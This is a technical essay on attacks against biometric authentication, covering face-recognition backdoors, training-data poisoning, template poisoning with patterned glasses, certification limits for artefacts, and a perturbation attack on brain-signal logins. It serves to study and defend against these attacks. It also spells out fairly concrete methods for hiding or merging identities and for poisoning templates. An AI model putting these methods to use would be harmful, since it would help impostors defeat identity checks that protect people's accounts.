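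Animal pictures made with a text-to-image generator don't strictly belong to any of the three classes. A generated cat is not a sample that a real cat produced, it doesn't imitate the class the classifier chooses, and it has no original from which to measure a change. Zero-effort is the closest match, because the attacker only chose the words and unusual photographs cause the same kind of errors. The attacker needed access to a generator and to the classifier's answers. An observer would see an animal in a strange scene and might find nothing suspicious. Training the classifier on a wider range of scenes is the appropriate repair, as it is for zero-effort attacks.

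Later methods use the classifier to shape the picture. *VENOM* (2025) steers a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, towards a chosen wrong label. Nearly all its attacks succeed when the attacker knows the classifier's parameters. *NatADiff* (2025) steers the diffusion process so that the pictures resemble natural photographs that classifiers misclassify.

These pictures are closer to perturbations than those of Zhu and colleagues. Running the diffusion model from the same noise without the steering can produce a picture that serves as the missing original. If an observer sees a cat in both pictures and only the steered one fools the classifier, the steering acts as a perturbation, although the pictures may differ in every pixel. A developer could compare the classifier's error rates on steered and unsteered pictures to find out how much of the attack's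 success comes from the steering and how much from an unusual scene.

### Ordinary faces and altered models

A person can also get past a face recognition system with an ordinary, live face because somebody changed the system beforehand. This falls outside the definition of a presentation attack used here, which requires the model to stay unchanged, but an investigator who sees only the camera's pictures can't distinguish it from a zero-effort attack.

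A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model err on inputs the attacker has chosen and work normally otherwise. Most backdoors respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) says a stealthy backdoor needs a trigger that people can't see and must not noticeably reduce the model's performance. An input with a trigger resembles a perturbed input, but an attacker who can make the model respond to a chosen pattern doesn't need to search for one that already fools it.

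In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) describe backdoors that need no trigger and respond to particular people in any ordinary photograph. One kind hides a person by making the system treat two pictures of them as different people. The second merges two people, so either can pass as the other. Both work by changing the last layer of the network, which computes the embedding.

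An attacker can hide a person by removing the direction in which all of that person's embeddings point from the embedding space. Suppose two pictures of the person have a similarity of 0.8 because they share this direction, and otherwise differ at random. Removing the direction leaves only the random differences, so the similarity falls to about 0. Other people's embeddings lose only one of 512 dimensions, so their scores hardly change. To merge two people, the attacker removes the direction that separates their embeddings.

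In tests on FaceNet, a widely used face recognition network, the altered model failed to match two pictures of a celebrity it was altered to hide 97% to 98% of the time. Another version matched Morgan Freeman to Scarlett Johansson 98.5% of the time. Accuracy on other people mostly fell by less than 0.05%. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this merged pair, because 10,000 people form about 50 million pairs, and merging one raises the overall false match rate by only about 2 in 100 million.

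Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, made one person's face match most other people's. They controlled the training and replaced some pairs of faces with pairs that included this person, labelled as matches. On an unaltered model, the person's pictures matched 0.6% to 1.8% of the people in a standard test set. The rate was 56% to 79% with 1% of the training pairs replaced, and 85% to 98% with 3% replaced. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the original 94.5%.

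Guo and colleagues leave open whether a photograph of this person would also work. If it did, anyone could use the backdoor. The photograph would be an artefact, but it would not show the victim, so presenting it would not be a replay attack on the matcher. PAD might still catch it, because PAD looks for paper or a screen regardless of whose face is on it.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in PAD by poisoning its training data. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a backdoor that only the attacker can use. The matcher correctly recognises a photograph of the owner, as in any replay, and the altered PAD accepts it. More training on artefacts would not necessarily fix this if the developer unknowingly kept using the poisoned data.

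Backdoors are a more realistic threat to a company that downloads its models than to one that trains its own. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) considers backdoors that require altered training data far from feasible, because outsiders usually know little about a deployed system and cannot change the data an existing model was trained on. This objection is strong for a company that trains its own models, but Guo and colleagues had in mind one that pays somebody else to do the training. Zehavi and colleagues' attacker needs no training data, only a public model to modify and republish as an improved version.

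The defences are to control who trains the model and to verify that the installed copy matches the one the trainers released. Searching for triggers doesn't help against Zehavi and colleagues' backdoors. They propose checking whether the last layer has lost a dimension, but also describe a version of the attack that passes this check.

### Templates that change a little at a time

An attacker may also be able to change the stored template without touching the model, if the system updates the template with accepted samples to keep up with changes such as a new beard or ageing. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) studied an attacker who exploits this with a photograph of the victim and repeated access to the device. The attacker first wears glasses with a computed pattern that makes the system accept them as the victim. Each accepted picture moves the template slightly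 towards the attacker, so the next pair of glasses needs to alter the attacker's appearance less, until the system accepts the attacker without glasses.

The speed depends on how the matcher uses the template. Suppose it holds ten samples at one point and accepts anything within a distance of 1. If the matcher measures distance from the average of all samples, a new one at the very edge moves the average by only 1/11, and ten such samples move it by

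1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/20 ≈ 0.67

If the matcher instead measures distance from the nearest sample, one new sample at the edge extends the matcher's reach in that direction from 1 to 2.

Lovisotto and colleagues found the same contrast when they simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims with three networks. They counted the attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. After one injected sample, it had succeeded for 1% to 4% of pairs with the averaging matcher and 38% to 61% with the nearest-sample matcher. After ten, it had succeeded for more than 70% of pairs with every combination of network and matcher they tested.

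These figures assume that the attacker knows the network. When the researchers designed the glasses using a different network, success after ten injections fell to around 15%, mainly because the system never accepted the glasses. They also added the glasses to photographs digitally, so they did not test whether printed glasses would give an attacker enough control.

The victim would notice little, because the system kept accepting the victim and rejecting other people almost as before. But each new sample from the attacker moves the template in the same direction, and a detector that looked for this pattern caught more than 99% of attacks by the second injection. Genuine changes can also move the template consistently in one direction. The detector was least reliable for people who had started wearing glasses, with an equal error rate of 11% to 15%. The system could avoid the problem by requiring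 a passcode before each update, as Windows Hello does.

The early attempts are perturbation attacks in which the attacker visibly wears odd glasses. In the last attempt, the attacker presents an unaltered face, and the system compares it with a changed template. In the terms of *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, the attack is both causative and exploratory, because the attacker interferes with learning by exploiting the classifier. A single label for the whole sequence would leave out either how it began or why it eventually worked without glasses.

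### Labelling each component

Most of these difficulties disappear if each label refers to one component at one moment. The next table labels the attacks on face recognition this way.

| Attack | Matcher | PAD | Change made earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the owner | Replay | Zero-effort | None |
| Photograph altered to pass PAD | Replay | Perturbation | None |
| Accomplice travelling on a morph | Looks like zero-effort | Not deceived | Blended photograph enrolled |
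| Stranger matching a universal picture | Looks like zero-effort | Not deceived | Perturbed photograph enrolled |
| One of two people merged by a backdoor | Looks like zero-effort | Not deceived | Weights edited |
| Attacker's bare face after template poisoning | Looks like zero-effort | Not deceived | Template shifted by perturbation attacks |

If each attack had only one label, the last four rows would all be classed as zero-effort attacks, and a developer might respond by improving the matcher. The repairs in the last column are instead changes to how the organisation takes photographs, obtains its models or updates its templates. PAD does not help in any of the four cases, because the person in front of the camera is live.

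Labelling components has drawbacks. The analyst has to know how the system works, which an outside tester may not, and some systems use a single network for both matching and PAD. The labels also don't show the overall risk. Zhang and colleagues' pictures passed both components 82.5% of the time, a rate that had to be measured on the whole system. Some cases remain ambiguous even for one component, such as the glasses with the victim's eyebrows or the cat that no camera photographed.

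Labelling each component of an attack is more useful for choosing a defence than labelling the whole attack, because it identifies which decision went wrong and why. The whole attack is the right unit for reporting success rates, since the result is the same for the attacker whichever component failed.

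## How biometrics and computer vision test against each class

Biometric certification and computer vision both measure ordinary error, but beyond that, certification concentrates on replay attacks and computer vision on perturbation attacks. To certify a face lock, a laboratory tries to get past the whole lock, with the matcher and presentation attack detection (PAD) both running. It uses other people's ordinary faces in one test and artefacts of the enrolled person in another, and the lock must meet a separate limit in each. Researchers who study the security of image classifiers mainly report accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy on perturbed ones.

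### Limits for strangers and for artefacts

The FIDO Alliance certifies the biometric parts of login devices at four BioLevels. It has a separate programme for software that compares a customer's selfie with the photo on an identity document. Google's Android sorts phones' biometric locks into three classes, with Class 3 the strictest. The next table gives the limits from the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) and Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*.

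| Level | Strangers accepted | Artefacts accepted | Owners rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO BioLevel 1 | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| FIDO BioLevel 1+ | 0.01% | 15% | 5% |
| FIDO BioLevel 2 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| FIDO BioLevel 2+ | 0.01% | 7% | 5% |
| FIDO identity check, level 1 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| FIDO identity check, level 2 | 0.033% | 7% | 5% or 7% |
| Android Class 1 | 0.002% | 20% to 30% | 10% |
| Android Class 2 | 0.002% | 7% to 20% | 10% |
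| Android Class 3 | 0.002% | up to 7% | 10% |

FIDO's figures for strangers are per transaction, which may include several attempts, so they differ slightly from the false match rate (FMR). FIDO's artefact limits apply to each type separately, and an identity check must also accept fewer than 4% of artefacts overall. Android's artefact figures cover all types together, and a lock may accept up to 40% of any one type.

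The three Android classes have the same limit on how often a lock may accept a stranger. They differ in how many artefacts a lock accepts and in how well the phone protects data from the sensor. A Class 3 lock can approve actions in other apps and can be used for up to 72 hours before the phone asks for a PIN or password. A Class 1 lock cannot approve actions in other apps, and the phone asks for a PIN or password after at most 24 hours.

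Android's strictest class allows artefacts to be accepted at 3,500 times the rate allowed for strangers, and BioLevel 2+ at 700 times. The difference is partly justified, because anyone who finds a phone can try their own face, whereas a good artefact takes some work and material from the victim. But once an attacker has the artefact, only the limit for artefacts matters. With a 7% chance of success per try, five independent tries would succeed at least once 30% of the time. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* wanted a limit closer to 1%, which would reduce that 30% to about 5%.

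FIDO's limits for strangers reflect how much a laboratory can measure. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 20% when *p* is about 1.61/*n*. A laboratory that sees no errors can therefore be 80% confident that the rate is below 1.61/*n*. Twenty-five people form 300 pairs, enough to support a limit of 0.54%. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs and support 0.033%, and 245 people form 29,890 pairs and support 0.005%. FIDO requires these numbers of people for its limits of 1%, 0.033% and 0.01% respectively. At the levels that require only 25 people, the vendor must also show from its own data that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000.

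The artefact tests are smaller. FIDO laboratories use 15 people and 14 types of artefact. Android's testers use at least ten people. They first move each artefact around the phone in steps of 10 degrees to find the position where it works best. Android recommends enough attempts for a margin of error of five percentage points, so a lock that accepts artefacts in 7% of test attempts may have a true acceptance rate between 2% and 12%.

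Android also counts an artefact only if it would unlock the phone with PAD switched off. This rule stops a manufacturer from getting a good score by testing with bad copies. It also means the matcher stops few of the test artefacts, so the result depends mostly on PAD.

Neither FIDO nor Android sets a limit for perturbed samples. FIDO's artefact tests cover attacks that need minimal expertise. Android's face test covers copies of the owner's face, and its guidance leaves out lights and computed patterns that might match many people. Android acknowledges that such attacks could work in principle and plans to revise the test if researchers demonstrate them.

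Requirements for protection against injection attacks are at an earlier stage. For identity checks, the FIDO Alliance requires vendors to document their protection, and the laboratory reviews the document but doesn't attack the system. NIST's requirement is in section 3.14 of its identity proofing guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* says a European standard in preparation will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect. Android 17's rules require phones to label each camera, and each frame it delivers, as built-in, external or virtual. An app could use the label to refuse video from a virtual camera, unless the attacker also controls the software that writes the label.

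### Why image benchmarks rarely include replays

Biometric testers once relied mainly on false accept and false reject rates. The Android Developers Blog (2018) described these rates as borrowed from machine learning, although biometric testers had used them for many years. SecureIDNews' *Biometrics in Android P operating system graded on new measures of security* explains that the rates did not account for an active attacker, so Android added one rate for spoofs and another for people who imitate the owner. In the voice imitation test, for example, participants listen to the owner and try to copy their tone and accent.

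*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 63% focused on computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of files.

The usual test of a defence gives the attacker direct access to the model, unlimited queries and full knowledge of the defence. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) criticises this practice and points out that all 31 evasion defences in a toolbox published by IBM either change the model or filter its inputs. The test does not measure protection elsewhere in the system, such as blocking a user after five failures. However, it makes models easy to compare and has exposed many defences that worked only against weak attacks.

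The fields differ partly because of what they protect. A face lock protects one person's phone or account, so the attacker needs the system to accept a particular identity. An image classifier supplies a description that another system acts on. An attacker who wants a car to drive through a junction only needs the car to miss the stop sign, and doesn't have to impersonate anyone.

The class "stop sign" also doesn't belong to anyone an attacker could impersonate. Every picture in ImageNet is a reproduction, and the correct label for a photograph of a dog is "dog", so a replay can't cause an error in such a benchmark. A replay causes an error only when a system treats the pictured object as present, as the cars did with projected pedestrians. To measure this, a benchmark would have to record whether each object was physically present.

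Observers also matter more to an attacker who alters a road sign, which other drivers can see, than to a thief alone with a stolen phone. Vision researchers therefore have a reason to study changes that people overlook.

Differences in effort and access widen the gap between how the two fields test. Anyone with a computer can repeat a perturbation test on public files. An artefact test needs people, cameras and copies of faces, and Android estimates that reaching the five-point margin takes 32 hours with ten people. Certification laboratories often can't compute gradients because, for example, the software that FIDO vendors supply takes a stored sample and returns only "accept" or "reject".

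### Brain signals as a side-by-side test

Tapal and Bagley needed only accept and reject decisions to attack authentication by brain signals. Their September 2026 study used six public datasets, two for each of three conditions: viewing a rapid series of images, resting and imagining hand movements. They analysed resting recordings with eyes open and eyes closed separately, giving eight sets of results.

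The attack program had 1,000 attempts and computed a reward after each one:

*r* = 0.7 × *a* + 0.3 × (1 − size of the change / size of the original signal)

Here *a* is 1 if the system accepted the recording and 0 if it did not. An accepted recording with a change a fifth the size of the signal would earn 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. For the next attempt, the program picked the kind of alteration with the highest value of

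average reward so far + √2 × √(ln *t* / *N*)

where *t* is the number of attempts so far and *N* the number that used this kind. The second term favours alterations the program has rarely tried. After 100 attempts it is 0.96 for a kind tried ten times and 0.43 for one tried 50 times. The program therefore samples all eight kinds at first and later concentrates on the best.

The next table shows the results for a classifier that compares each recording with the user's stored average, at the threshold meant to reject 10% of genuine recordings.

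| Condition and dataset | Genuine recordings accepted | Unmodified impostors accepted | Altered impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image series, Zhang | 76% | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| Image series, Won | 83% | 11.1% | 16.2% |
| Rest, eyes open, Wang | 90% | 81.8% | 78.4% |
| Rest, eyes closed, Wang | 90% | 81.2% | 76.0% |
| Rest, eyes open, COG-BCI | 90% | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| Rest, eyes closed, COG-BCI | 90% | 84.2% | 78.8% |
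| Imagined movement, Cho | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Imagined movement, Lee | 89% | 7.4% | 5.4% |

The first column also gives a rough estimate for replay, which Tapal and Bagley did not test. If an attacker could feed an exact copy of the victim's recording into the system, the matcher would accept it as often as the original, 76% to 90% of the time. An attacker who replayed a recording they knew the system had accepted before would succeed more often.

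When people were at rest, the system accepted strangers almost as often as the owner. Submitting someone else's stolen recording under the target's name is still a zero-effort attack if attacks are classified by the origin of the signal. An impostor may not even need to steal a recording, because a stranger wearing the electrodes would produce the same kind of signal.

In the resting condition, raising the threshold until false acceptances and false rejections are equally common still lets in 35% to 49% of unmodified impostors and rejects the same share of genuine recordings. Tapal and Bagley attribute this to large variation in each person's resting signals compared with the differences between people. They recommend against using resting signals for authentication.

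With the image series, the gain from alteration in the Won dataset is uncertain, because the success rate fell from 16.2% to 12.6% in a second run with a different random seed. That is only 1.5 points above the rate for unmodified recordings. But the table's averages include many attempts with ineffective alterations. The most successful kind of alteration worked 18% of the time in one dataset and 34% in the other, so an attacker who already knew which kind to use could gain much more from alteration than the averages suggest.

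Tapal and Bagley also tested systems with recordings made under a different condition from enrollment. Systems based on resting signals accepted 46% of recordings made during other tasks, while systems based on imagined movement accepted none. Tapal and Bagley call these recordings unmodified, but they had first adjusted the signal strength to match the enrolled signals. Without that adjustment, the resting systems accepted none. The 46% therefore isn't a pure zero-effort rate, although the adjustment is simple and doesn't depend on the victim.

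### Does safety in one class carry over to another?

A classifier with a low false match rate (FMR) may still be vulnerable to replay and perturbation attacks. A high FMR does show weakness against perturbation, because an attacker who is allowed to change a sample can also submit it unchanged, so the best perturbation attack succeeds at least as often as a zero-effort attack. The resting signals seem to be an exception only because the program had to alter every recording.

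A low false match rate (FMR) does not guarantee resistance to perturbation or replay attacks. Strangers' samples may all lie just outside the region that the system accepts, which would make perturbation easy. Replay can also succeed when the FMR is low. The Dermalog fingerprint system rejected nearly all strangers' live fingers but accepted half of the fake copies of the enrolled finger.

In the brain-signal study, imagined movement had the lowest rates for both unmodified and altered recordings, and resting had the highest for both, which offers some support for the developer's hope. But a comparison of classifiers on the image series shows that the inference can fail. Tapal and Bagley repeated the attacks on a linear support vector machine, which learns a boundary between each user and everybody else. They also used two neural networks that generate changes instead of choosing from eight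 kinds.

| Dataset and classifier | Equal error rate | Accepted, eight kinds of alteration | Accepted, two generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, stored average | 15.4% | 13.5% | 2.9% and 2.4% |
| Zhang, learned boundary | 1.4% | 1.0% | 18.8% and 20.4% |
| Won, stored average | 15.3% | 16.2% | 0% and 0% |
| Won, learned boundary | 1.0% | 0.9% | 19.2% and 19.5% |

The learned boundary reduced ordinary errors by more than 90% and almost stopped the first attack, but it did far worse than the simple classifier against the generators. Resistance did not carry over even from one perturbation attack to another. A tester who had run only the first attack would have wrongly concluded that the more accurate classifier was also more secure.

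The generators' changes were large, adding 32% to 48% of the original signal's magnitude, so a second check might detect them. The risk varied greatly between people. In the Won dataset, the spread around the average was almost as wide as possible, which suggests that the forgeries nearly always worked for about three of the 15 participants and rarely for the others.

A classifier can also have a low attack success rate because it rejects most genuine users too. A third classifier, Gaussian Naïve Bayes, accepted at most 0.1% of the altered recordings from the image series. At the same threshold, it rejected 79% of genuine recordings in one dataset and 52% in the other, so it is hard to tell how much of its resistance to the attack came from strictness in general.

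Recognition can also get worse while the attack success rate stays the same. Enrolling people in one session and testing them in another raised the equal error rate for imagined movement in the Lee dataset from 7.6% to 35.4%, but the system still accepted about 5% of altered recordings.

### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* argues that attackers who defeat machine learning in practice mostly use guesswork and simple tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues base this on case studies from industry and on the economics of crime. A deployed model is one part of a larger system, and outsiders often can't see its output. On Facebook, for instance, a spammer may not learn whether a classifier, another rule or a person removed a post, or may learn only after a delay. Attackers also choose the cheapest method that works. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company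 Sophos, argued that the main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, rather than computing an adversarial example.

The case studies concern spam, phishing pages and malware, so they are indirect evidence about cameras. They also date from 2022, and Berlin's argument weakens as such tools become cheaper to build.

Eykholt and colleagues make a similar point by examining a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who knows the detection model and at least part of the access log. Thirty percent of one week's log is about 24,700 requests, but a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only 140. Anyone with the access the attack assumes could probably bypass the detector entirely.

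Evidence from identity checks also points mainly to other methods. At a workshop held by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the standards body ETSI, Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari described attacks that alter pixels or tamper with the labels of training data. Panellists warned that combining deepfakes with adversarial attacks could be a particular threat. These speakers were describing what attackers could do. In describing the fraud it had seen, IDnow named social engineering as the most common method, according to Biometric Update's *Workshop showcases EU progress on remote identity proofing, but fragmentation persists*. Two other companies, Ubble and Veriff, put fraud at roughly 5% to 8% of attempts, and Veriff reported up to 10% for cryptocurrency services.

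Social engineering can defeat an identity check without any of the three attacks. If a fraudster persuades someone to complete a check with their own face and passport, the matcher and presentation attack detection (PAD) both give the correct result. The error is assuming that the person understands and wants what they are approving.

More recent reports emphasise deepfakes and injection. Biometric Update's *EU cybersecurity agency outlines good practices for remote identity proofing* reported ENISA's 2024 finding that people in the field considered deepfake presentations and injection attacks the hardest to counter. In February 2026, a representative of the testing laboratory Ingenium described PAD as fairly mature and injection as the industry's main fear, in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*. Most injection attacks targeted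 Android devices. A 2026 market report by Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence forecast more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028.

These reports are weak evidence of how common each class is. The forecast comes from companies that sell the market report, and Ingenium sells tests for injection. The published injection totals also combine stolen videos, deepfakes and altered pictures of the fraudster.

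Incident data also over-represents attacks that leave evidence. An investigator can find a mask, a virtual camera or the marks of a deepfake generator. A stranger accepted by chance leaves an ordinary picture of a live face, and a successful faint perturbation may look much the same, so a lack of reports doesn't prove that either is rare. Still, a stolen or generated copy of the victim usually works on many systems, while a perturbation has to suit a particular model. Together with the accounts from industry, this makes replay a more likely choice than perturbation for identity fraud today.

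### The case for testing perturbations anyway

The spread of injection attacks strengthens the case for testing perturbations, because an attacker who injects a file controls every pixel and avoids the difficulties of printing, lighting and the camera. Presentation attack detection (PAD) offers little protection because it was not designed to recognise injected data, as the laboratory specialist Kevin Carta told the ENISA workshop.

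Attackers may also change methods when defenders block the easier ones. Apruzzese and colleagues say the purpose of security is to raise the attacker's costs, and they acknowledge the argument that nobody can rule out stronger attackers in future. Better detection of masks and deepfakes would make perturbation more attractive. Perturbation can also help a replay get past PAD, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' photographs. A certification test that uses only ordinary photographs would miss this weakness.

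Laboratories could start with the software that FIDO vendors already supply to them, which accepts stored samples and returns a decision. Tapal and Bagley's eight-way search needed nothing more. A laboratory could submit strangers' samples with and without alterations and report both acceptance rates, so that nobody mistakes a high false match rate for a successful perturbation. It could run the same comparison on copies of the owner's face to see whether alterations help them get past presentation attack detection.

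A test would need a realistic limit on the number of attempts. Tapal and Bagley allowed 1,000, whereas a FIDO-certified identity check must stop after five transactions. But an attacker might practise on their own account or a similar model before trying the victim's account. A fair test would therefore allow a long search on one copy of the system, then only five attempts against a different enrolled person.
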